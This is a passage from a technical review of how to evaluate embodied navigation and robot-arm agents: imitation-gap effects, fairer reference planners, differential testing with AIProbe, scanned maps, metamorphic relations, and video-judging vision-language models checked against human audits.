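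In another test, TunnelVision, the student sees only what is in front of it and has to turn to look around, while the teacher sees obstacles on all sides and never needs to turn. A student that copied the teacher succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 100% for RAIL. An action-matching oracle with the teacher's view would count each turn to look around as a wasted move.

RAIL's teacher would be a fairer standard than an ordinary planner. But the tests took place in small artificial worlds, and Mammadov and colleagues don't prove that the student can always reproduce what the teacher does.

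### A bad judge can be a good teacher

Experiments in simulated homes have produced conflicting results on how harmful the imitation gap is. Ramrakhya and colleagues trained ObjectNav agents on about 12 million steps of three kinds of example, and the agents trained on shortest paths performed very poorly. Ehsani and colleagues later trained SPOC on shortest paths and got better results than with an expert that explores.

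| Experiment | What the agent copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ramrakhya and colleagues | Shortest paths | 6.4% |
| Ramrakhya and colleagues | A program that heads for unexplored areas | 44.9% |
| Ramrakhya and colleagues | People searching | 64.1% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | Shortest paths | 57.0% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | A planner that explores room by room | 46.5% |

SPOC also beat an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which succeeded in 36.5% of runs despite training for twice as long. SPOC looked into rooms, left them when the object wasn't there and retraced its steps, although the expert it copied had never searched for anything. Weihs, who had helped prove that copying such experts can fail, also worked on SPOC.

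Ehsani and colleagues credit the amount and variety of training data, along with better image encoders and a longer memory. With 100,000 training episodes, the success rate was 57.0% when the episodes were spread over 10,000 houses and 43.5% when they were spread over only 100. Ehsani and colleagues suggest that Ramrakhya and colleagues' 120 scenes may have been too few.

That can't be the whole explanation, because 43.5% from 100 houses is still far above 6.4%. The image encoder and memory probably matter at least as much. A version of SPOC trained on several tasks succeeded in 55.0% of its object searches, but in only 19.6% with an older encoder and 34.0% with a memory of 10 images instead of 100. The tests also differed, since SPOC searched computer-generated houses rather than scanned ones.

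SPOC's success is consistent with the proof. The lighthouse result depends on both ends being equally likely to hold the goal, whatever the student has done so far. In recordings of the teacher's own walks, this stops being true after the first step. If the teacher stepped right, the goal was on the right, so a student that remembers its last action learns to keep going right. It reaches one end quickly instead of wandering, but it has no example of turning back. SPOC may have learned to turn back from episodes that began in a room without the object, where the expert's first move was to leave.

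A learner can benefit from the expert's examples because it averages over thousands of houses. The mug's location in any one house has little influence, but the learner still learns that mugs are usually in kitchens. A test compares one run in one house with one route, so the expert's knowledge of where the mug is doesn't get averaged out. If a tester graded SPOC against the planner that trained it, many of the moves that make it a good searcher would count as errors.

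Efficiency scores already show signs of this. When Ehsani and colleagues gave SPOC the simulator's own object detections, its success rate rose from 55.0% to 85.0%. But the average efficiency of its successful runs, measured by episode length, fell from 77% to 72%, most likely because it now also found objects that took more searching.

The same effect is much larger in Ramrakhya and colleagues' results. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives an efficiency of 78% for the agent that copied shortest paths and 42% for the one that copied people. The shortest-path agent probably succeeded only when the object was easy to find. Testers should be wary of comparing efficiency between agents with very different success rates.

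### Fairer references

One solution is to give the reference only the information the agent could have seen so far. *MultiON* (Wani, Patel and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea on a task where an agent must find one, two or three coloured cylinders in a set order. An agent called OracleMap receives a correct map of the whole building with the cylinders marked. OracleEgoMap receives the same map, but each part appears only once the agent has seen it. The program checks the depth image so that the agent can't see through walls.

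The table gives the success rate first and SPL second.

| Map | One object | Two objects | Three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole map (OracleMap) | 94% / 77% | 74% / 59% | 48% / 38% |
| Map revealed gradually (OracleEgoMap) | 83% / 65% | 64% / 49% | 37% / 25% |
| No map | 62% / 35% | 24% / 13% | 10% / 4% |

The first two agents had the same design and training, so the difference between their scores shows roughly how much not knowing the building hurts performance. With a single object, the difference is 11 points of success and 12 points of SPL. An agent with an SPL of 60% would reach 78% of OracleMap's score but 92% of OracleEgoMap's, so it would seem to have much less room for improvement when compared with OracleEgoMap. Wani and colleagues call OracleEgoMap the more conservative "high bar".

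Both agents are trained networks rather than planners, so their scores are not an upper limit on performance. A version of OracleMap that received the cylinders' positions but no information about walls did better on three objects (59% and 42%) than the version that received both. Wani and colleagues suspect that the version with both needed more training.

A planner could use the gradually revealed map instead. It might head for the nearest unexplored area until the object appeared, then take the shortest path to it. Such a planner would be easy to reproduce, but an agent that knew to look for towels in bathrooms could beat it.

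Even an expert limited to the same sensor inputs as the agent is a poor guide to the exact route, because it has to pick one of several equally good orders in which to visit the corridors. It is safer to compare how far the agent and the expert walk.

#### Judging the route after the goal comes into view

Another option is to keep the all-knowing expert but start scoring only when the agent first has the goal in view. The simulator can identify that moment from its labels for every pixel in the agent's view. From then on, the expert has little information that the agent lacks.

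Suppose a robot starts 10 m from a towel, searches for 30 m, sees the towel from 4 m away and walks 5 m to reach it. Its SPL for the whole run is 10/35, or 0.29, but its score for the part after the towel comes into view is 4/5, or 0.8. If the robot had failed to recognise the towel and walked another 36 m before coming back to it, that part would score 4/40, or 0.1. The low score would be fair, because the robot had the information it needed.

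This works well for the later objects in MultiON. An agent may see the third cylinder on its way to the first. It then only has to remember where the third one was, so a long search for it is a failure of memory.

The method has limits. The agent might see the towel through a window without seeing the route to it. In the corridor example, the agent sees the towel only on arrival, so there is nothing left to score. The method also doesn't measure how well the agent searches. Anderson and colleagues suggest measuring exploration by how much of a building an agent covers within a fixed distance, but an agent looking for a towel has no reason to cover the garage.

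Many benchmarks also report an oracle success rate, which counts a run as successful if the agent came within range of the goal at any time, even if it didn't stop there. A rate much higher than the ordinary success rate suggests that the agent has trouble recognising the goal or knowing when to stop. But the agent may never have seen the goal. The 2026 survey's formula uses straight-line distance, so passing within 3 m on the other side of a wall would count.

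#### Comparing the agent with other searchers

Anderson and colleagues call SPL "rather stringent" and recommend measuring people on the same dataset to find out what a good score is. *Habitat-Web* (2022) reports such scores for people who searched for objects in simulated buildings through a web page. Each person's average SPL fell between 25.2% and 68.2%, and the most common value was around 50%. The person with the highest score did only six episodes. An agent that scores 50% in those buildings is therefore about as efficient as a typical person, even though its score is only half the expert's.

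One person's route is no better than a planner's as a standard for route matching. When 20 people started from the same place and looked for a cabinet, they often went to different cabinets, and some who chose the same one took different routes to it.

The best agent known so far can also serve as the reference, as long as it has the same sensors and instructions as the agent being tested. It should attempt each episode several times, because a single attempt may succeed quickly by luck. The tester can then compare the average distances the two agents walked. In the four-corridor example, the best search averages four corridor lengths, so an agent that averages five walks 25% further than it needs to. The tester should compare distances only on episodes that both agents complete, and report their success rates separately. When a better agent appears, the tester will need to replace the reference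 and recalculate the old scores.

#### Counting only the mistakes an agent could avoid

ADVISOR, a training method from Weihs and colleagues, could offer a way to keep step-by-step scoring. During training, an extra network predicts the teacher's action from the student's observations. The student copies the teacher where these predictions are accurate and learns mainly from rewards where they aren't.

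A tester could train a similar network and count a departure from the expert's action as an error only where the network had predicted that action with high confidence. At the junction, it would give each corridor a probability of about 25%, so any choice would be acceptable. Once the towel was in view, it would predict the expert's next step with near certainty, and walking away would count as an error. The network would need testing on buildings it hadn't trained on, because it might have memorised where things are in the training buildings. A weak network might also be uncertain where the right action is clear, and the oracle would then miss real mistakes.

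#### Letting the agent explore first

Testers can also change the test so that the agent can learn what the expert knows. Anderson and colleagues describe versions of navigation in which the agent first receives a recording of someone exploring the building, or can explore it alone for a fixed distance. If the agent saw the towel during that tour, a planner's shortest route is a reasonable standard for the next trip. This test suits a household robot that will spend years in the same home, but it measures how well the robot remembers a building rather than how well it searches a new one.

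## What can replace the oracle when privileged information is unavailable?

A robot tested in a real house has no simulator to supply privileged information, and some simulators do not let the tester read the map or the list of objects. In either case, the tester needs a substitute for the expert planner and the success predicate. Some substitutes still need a working simulator, while others need only a scan of the building, a second run of the same robot, or a video and someone to judge it.

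### Trying actions in a simulator that can't be inspected

When an agent fails and no privileged information is available, the tester doesn't know whether the task was possible. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand et al., 2025) presents AIProbe, which gives the same task to a planner that also lacks this information. The planner tries actions in the simulator and observes the results. AIProbe records an agent error if the planner completes the task, and otherwise an environment error, meaning that no agent could have succeeded.

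AIProbe chooses its tests by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a limited number of samples evenly over the range of every setting. To create 100 environments, for example, it divides each range into 100 equal intervals and takes one value from each. It then samples again to place the objects and choose the start and the goal.

The simplest of the five test domains is a square grid with lava tiles. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and it fails if it steps onto lava. Suppose lava fills the middle column of a 5 by 5 grid. The agent starts halfway up the left column, facing the goal on the opposite side. The planner can reach only the 10 cells to the left of the lava. Four headings per cell make 40 situations, and trying three actions in each takes 120 trials. Every trial leads to one of those 40 situations or into lava, which proves that no route exists.

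If the top cell of the middle column has no lava, the planner finds a route through the gap with eight moves and three turns. An agent whose model leaves out lava walks straight ahead and dies on its second move. AIProbe records an agent error because a safe route exists.

The planner still needs the simulator to report the state after each attempt (here the cell and heading) and to allow a return to an earlier state. A planner that couldn't recognise a state it had already reached would have to treat every sequence of actions separately, and there are 177,147 sequences of 11 actions.

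Mehta and colleagues generated 10,000 tasks per domain and repeated this with 10 random seeds. They tested a standard version of each agent and three flawed versions, which lacked part of the agent's input, part of its reward, or both. The table shows the averages.

| Domain | Possible tasks | Impossible tasks | Unresolved tasks | Agent errors, standard version | Agent errors, flawed versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
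| Aircraft collision avoidance | 9,975 | 25 | 0 | 263 | 96–125 |
| Three agents sharing out three landmarks | 9,939 | 48 | 14 | 98 | 3,373–8,998 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 933 | 7,692 | 268 | 675–833 |
| Lava grid | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 0 | 2,138 |
| Two-legged walker | – | – | 10,000 | – | – |

All 6,815 tasks that the standard agent failed in the lava grid were impossible, probably because the sampling fills about half of an average grid with lava. Without the check, a developer might have tried to repair an agent that had nothing wrong with it.

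The aircraft results are harder to interpret. The flawed versions of the agent made fewer errors than the standard one because they flew faster and so avoided some collisions. The paper also reports inconsistent totals for the standard agent, with about 54 failures in one comparison and 483 in another.

AIProbe couldn't attribute any of the walker's failures, although the standard version failed 7,880 tasks. The walker's physics engine doesn't always produce the same result from the same actions, so a plan that worked once might not work again.

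#### An unfinished search proves nothing

Finding a plan that works proves that a task is possible, but failing to find one proves that it is impossible only if the search has tried every possible plan, as in the 5 by 5 grid. AIProbe's main search tries only a sample. It estimates how many actions the goal requires, simulates random sequences of that length, and continues from wherever they end. If this fails, AIProbe runs a breadth-first search, which tries every sequence of one action, then every sequence of two, and so on. Breadth-first search can prove that a task is impossible, but it may not finish in a large domain.

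Mehta and colleagues compared AIProbe's search with breadth-first search, allowing 30 minutes per task. On the lava grid, both classified 3,062 tasks as possible and 6,938 as impossible. Across the aircraft, landmark and Flappy Bird domains, AIProbe's search classified 873 tasks as impossible, while breadth-first search classified 23. In Flappy Bird, breadth-first search ran out of time on 8,569 of the 10,000 tasks. Most of the 873 may be impossible, but the comparison doesn't establish that. A tester should count a task as an environment error only when a search has exhausted every possibility, and as unresolved otherwise.

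A verdict of agent error can also be unfair, because the planner can go back and try again while the agent gets one attempt. In the example of a towel at the end of one of four corridors, even a perfect searcher fails a quarter of the time if the step limit allows only five corridor lengths. AIProbe's planner would return to the junction after each wrong guess, without adding the guess to its route, and eventually produce a route only one corridor long. All of the searcher's failures would therefore count as agent errors.

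### Maps rebuilt from sensors

For a real building, Chen and colleagues suggest computing shortest paths on a reconstructed graph. The planner stays the same, but its map comes from a scan and contains scanning errors.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Geometrically Grounded Simulation for Open-World Embodied AI*, did this on a large scale. Their dataset, Wanderland, has 530 indoor and outdoor scenes from New York City and Jersey City, covering 3.8 million square metres. People walked through each place with a handheld scanner that combines cameras, a motion sensor and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Software turned the measurements into a mesh, found the walkable surface and computed collision-free expert routes across that surface.

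The lidar matters because cameras alone produce much less accurate maps. Liu and colleagues tested eight camera-only methods on scenes less than 100 m across, using their own lidar-based reconstruction as the reference. The lowest median error in camera position was 2.8 m. Ordinary images don't reveal absolute size, and after the researchers corrected the scale, the lowest median fell to 30 cm. The lowest median rotation error was 5 degrees. But the method with the 30 cm median had a mean position error of 4.8 m, so its errors in some scenes must have been very large.

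#### How a fault in the map changes the expected route

Suppose the towel is 4 m away through a doorway, or 12 m away by the hall. If the door was closed during the scan but is open during the test, the map shows a solid wall there and the expected route is 12 m long. A robot that uses the doorway travels only 4 m, but its SPL is still 1, because SPL cannot exceed 1. A robot that takes the 12 m detour also gets 1, when it should get 0.33. An oracle that compares whole routes is worse, since it penalises the robot that used the doorway.

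A false opening in a scan can make a robot's score too low. Laser pulses can pass through glass, so the scan may miss a glass wall and show a 4 m route straight through it. A robot that takes the best real route then gets an SPL of 0.33 instead of 1.

This kind of fault can also damage the robot. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* reports physical trials in which a wheeled robot collided with parts of staircases below its lidar's scanning plane. Its map showed them as open floor. An expert planner with the same map would have sent the robot the same way.

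Position drift is a gradual error in the scanner's estimate of where it is. If the estimated heading is off by 5 degrees along a 20 m corridor, the far end of the corridor is mapped 1.7 m out of place. Drift can also make a gap look too narrow to use. A robot 60 cm wide fits through an 80 cm doorway, but if the scanner records one side of the frame 30 cm too far in, the doorway on the map is only 50 cm wide and the planner has to find another route.

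Small map errors affect a score less than they affect which places the map shows as connected. If the whole reference route is shifted 30 cm to one side, a robot that walks the correct route still has an nDTW of about 0.90 with the usual 3 m threshold. A tester should therefore check the doorways first, by walking the expected routes in the real building and noting where the map shows a wall or an opening that doesn't exist.

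Liu and colleagues also evaluated the same navigation models in environments built by an earlier camera-only method, where all the models had much lower success rates than in Wanderland. The quality of the map can therefore change an agent's score considerably, but both sets of runs took place in simulation, so we can't tell from them which score is closer to a real robot's.

### Comparing one run with another

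Metamorphic testing compares two runs of the agent, so it needs neither a map nor a correct answer. The tester runs the agent once, changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect, and runs it again. The expected connection between the runs is called a metamorphic relation.

For example, "Walk to the mirror in the bathroom" and "Go to the bathroom mirror" should lead a robot to the same place, so the tester only has to measure the distance between the two stopping points. The robot should also stop there if it starts halfway along its earlier route. Comparing stopping points rather than routes avoids penalising a robot for going round the other side of an obstacle.

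Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, tested five relations on simulated robot arms:

- Replacing the verb with a synonym, such as "grab" for "pick", shouldn't change the arm's path.
- Adding an object that isn't in the way shouldn't change it either.
- Nor should making the scene slightly brighter or darker.
- Negating the instruction ("Don't pick the apple") should change the path clearly.
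- Moving the target should change the path by a similar amount.

For the last relation, the tester sets lower and upper limits on how much the path should change. If the limits are half and twice the distance moved, shifting an apple by 20 cm should change the path by 10 to 40 cm.

Valle and colleagues measured the change with the Fréchet distance. It is the largest gap between two points that each travel along one of the paths, never backwards, varying their speeds to keep that gap as small as possible. Dynamic time warping instead adds up all the gaps.

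The experiment used five robot models and four tasks. Valle and colleagues applied all five relations to each of 1,864 runs that had passed a check on the final state, which gave 9,320 pairs. They also applied the final-state check to the second run of each pair. The table shows which method reported a failure.

| Distance threshold | Final-state check only | Metamorphic relation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
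| 0.1 m | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 |
| 0.2 m | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 |
| 0.3 m | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 |

The relations exposed problems that the final-state check can't detect, such as shaky movements, collisions and needless detours. But the number of violations is a poor measure of how faulty the robots are, because the researchers set the thresholds at roughly the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances they had measured in a preliminary analysis. About 80%, 50% and 20% of pairs should therefore exceed them, whatever the quality of the robots, and the actual shares were 77%, 48% and 25%.

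Running each instruction twice without changing it would give a better threshold. If 95% of these pairs differ by less than 0.15 m, a larger difference after a synonym is substituted is probably at least partly due to the synonym.

Some violations may also be sensible behaviour. Adding an object caused the most violations in most combinations of model and task. Valle and colleagues describe the added object as far from the target, but they placed it only 10 cm away, so a robot arm could reasonably swing wide to avoid knocking it over.

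The main mistakes this method misses are those the agent makes every time. A robot that takes "towel" to mean the bath mat will go to the bath mat under both wordings and satisfy the relation. The experiment couldn't include this case because it used only first runs that had succeeded. Choosing those runs also required the simulator's final-state check, which a tester with a physical robot may not have.

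Path-based relations also miss small errors that make the task fail. For example, a gripper that closes 2 cm too early follows almost the right path but leaves the apple on the table. With the 0.3 m threshold, these relations missed 67% of the failures that the final-state check found, and even with the 0.1 m threshold they missed 15%.

### Models that judge a video

A vision-language model can judge from a recording whether a robot carried out its instruction. Like an annotation model, it uses no privileged information and can make the same mistakes as the agent being tested.

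VISOR (Saurabh et al.) tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,032 videos of simulated robot arms, half of which showed failed runs. Both models are from 2025 and have successors. The table gives each model's precision and recall in identifying successful runs.

| Task | GPT-4.1, precision / recall | Gemini 2.5 Flash, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 84% / 25% | 56% / 73% |
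| Pick up an object | 78% / 54% | 61% / 84% |
| Put an object in a container | 98% / 74% | 78% / 65% |
| Put an object on another | 96% / 75% | 67% / 87% |

Half of the videos show failures, so we can also use these figures to calculate the share of failures that each model wrongly marked as successes. Gemini did this for about 54% of the failed pick-ups, and GPT-4.1 for less than 2% of the failed attempts to put an object in a container. The models tended to accept near misses, movements that looked right but left out part of the task, and the right action with the wrong object, such as putting a Coca-Cola can in the basket instead of the Pepsi named in the instruction.

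The models' confidence was little help in finding these mistakes, since Gemini's average probability for its chosen answer was at least 99.99% on every task. Getting a verdict from a second model costs only about three cents and takes about seven seconds per video, and Saurabh and colleagues suggest combining the two verdicts by a vote. With only two models, that usually means sending disagreements to a person.

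Real robots provide a more direct test. *OSCAR* (2026) had GPT-5 judge 100 clips of physical robots that people had already labelled, 50 as successes and 50 as failures. GPT-5 agreed with the human labels on 78 clips, 33 of the successes and 45 of the failures.

The paper concludes that GPT-5 under-reports success rather than inflating it, but this depends on how good the robot is. If *T* is the true success rate, the rate according to the judge is:

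0.66*T* + 0.10(1 − *T*) = 0.10 + 0.56*T*

The judge would give a robot that succeeds in 90% of its runs a score of about 60%, and one that succeeds in 10% a score of about 16%. It overstates the success rate of any robot that succeeds in less than about 23% of its runs. It also shrinks differences in success rate, so a 20-point improvement would look like 11 points.

Other robots and tasks may produce different error rates. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) compared 22 models on 2,831 recordings of 14 types of physical robot, using human-verified progress scores from 1 to 5. No model did well on every kind of task. Two fairly small models that the team trained for this purpose came first and fourth, ahead of much larger general-purpose models.

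Training such a judge requires examples of failure, but most collections of robot recordings consist of successes. Lee and colleagues created failures by keeping the video and changing the instruction, so a video of a robot picking up a Pepsi can becomes a failed attempt to pick up a Coca-Cola can. They also cut successful videos short to show unfinished tasks. A tester can use both methods to check whether a judge notices the wrong object or an incomplete action.

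*RoboJev* (2026) is a publicly released judge that learns from success and failure labels. Its training set includes RoboReward data, so if both judges approve a run, their approvals are not independent checks.

#### A judge for one robot in one place

A judge can be more reliable if it only has to recognise one outcome in one scene. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) set up robot arms that test themselves around the clock. For each task, a person steers the arm for less than 10 minutes to collect about 1,000 images of success and failure. The team then trains a vision-language model on these images to answer one question, such as whether the drawer is open.

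A second trained model controls the arm between runs and puts the objects back. It learns from about 100 demonstrations, which usually take less than two hours to record. Another classifier checks whether the reset worked, because a robot can't fairly be tested on opening a drawer that is already open. If repeated resets fail, for example because an object has fallen off the table, the system calls a person.

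This happened about three times in 24 hours, enough time for the system to complete around 500 runs. Zhou and colleagues report that the results closely match those of human evaluators and that the system cuts the time people spend supervising by more than 99%. Each new task still takes one to three hours of human work to set up. The judge uses only the final image, so, like a success predicate, it can't detect whether the robot hit something on the way.

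### Human checks and physical trials

People can judge a sample of the runs and leave the rest to a model. Chen and colleagues propose a similar approach for CanTest, in which people would check a few important objects or points on a route and use the results to set the error thresholds. They also suggest training substitute oracles on records of real runs, including demonstrations and human corrections.

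The sample can correct the model's bias. Suppose a judge with GPT-5's error rates assesses 1,000 runs, half of which really succeeded. It passes 380 and fails 620. A person rechecks 50 from each group and finds that 43 of the passed runs and 14 of the failed ones were successes. The corrected number of successes is:

380 × 43/50 + 620 × 14/50 ≈ 500

This gives the correct rate of 50% instead of 38%, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Checking 100 random runs by hand, without any judge, would have given a margin of about 10 points, so a judge this inaccurate saves little human work. If the judge were right about 95% of successes and 95% of failures, the same 100 checks would bring the margin down to about 4 points.

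People can also judge things that a distance rule misses. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* ran physical trials of two navigation systems in ten settings, including a library, a café, homes and a garden. Both systems received the same 100 instructions and had one attempt at each. One system used a single forward-facing camera, while the other used a panoramic camera, lidar and a map that it built as it moved.

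A run counted as an ordinary success if the robot stopped within 3 m of the goal, measured in a straight line. For a strict success, a person also had to agree that the robot had stopped in the right place. If the instruction was to stop once outside the door, a run where the robot stopped just inside it counted as an ordinary success but not a strict one.

| Result | Single camera | Panoramic camera, lidar and map |
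|---|---|---|
| Success in simulation | 61% | 66% |
| Success on the physical robot | 22% | 51% |
| Strict success | 17% | 37% |
| Runs with a collision | 51% | 7% |

People rejected 19 of the 73 runs that passed the distance rule, or about a quarter. A distance rule can therefore pass many runs that should fail, whereas the audits of simulator verdicts mostly found correct runs that had been rejected.

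Simulation can also understate the effect of collisions. Some simulators let an agent slide along a wall after hitting it, so it can still reach its goal. In these trials a collision ended the run, and the single-camera system collided in more than half of its runs.

The results don't show which navigation method is better in general, because the two robots also had different sensors and movement control. A physical trial measures the combined effect of all three, which is useful for deciding whether to deploy a particular robot but much less useful for working out which part to fix.

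Physical trials are also small. With 100 runs per system, each success rate has a margin of error of up to about 10 points. The comparison on instructions that required turning back used ten runs per system. One system completed none of them, and the other completed two.

| Substitute | What it needs | What it can judge | Characteristic mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by trial and error | A repeatable simulator that reports the state and can return to an earlier one | Whether a failed task was possible | Treating an unfinished search as proof that the task is impossible |
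| Map rebuilt from sensors | An accurate scan of the place | The route and the distance still to go | Closing a real doorway or leaving a gap where there is an obstacle |
| Metamorphic relation | Two comparable runs and a threshold for the difference | Whether the agent behaves consistently | Passing an agent that makes the same error every time |
| Model that judges a video | A recording, the instruction and some human labels to measure its accuracy | Whether the task appears complete | Passing near misses and wrong objects, or rejecting real successes |
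| Human check | People's time and a clear rule for success | Success, quality and whether the result fits the instruction | Drawing conclusions from too few runs |
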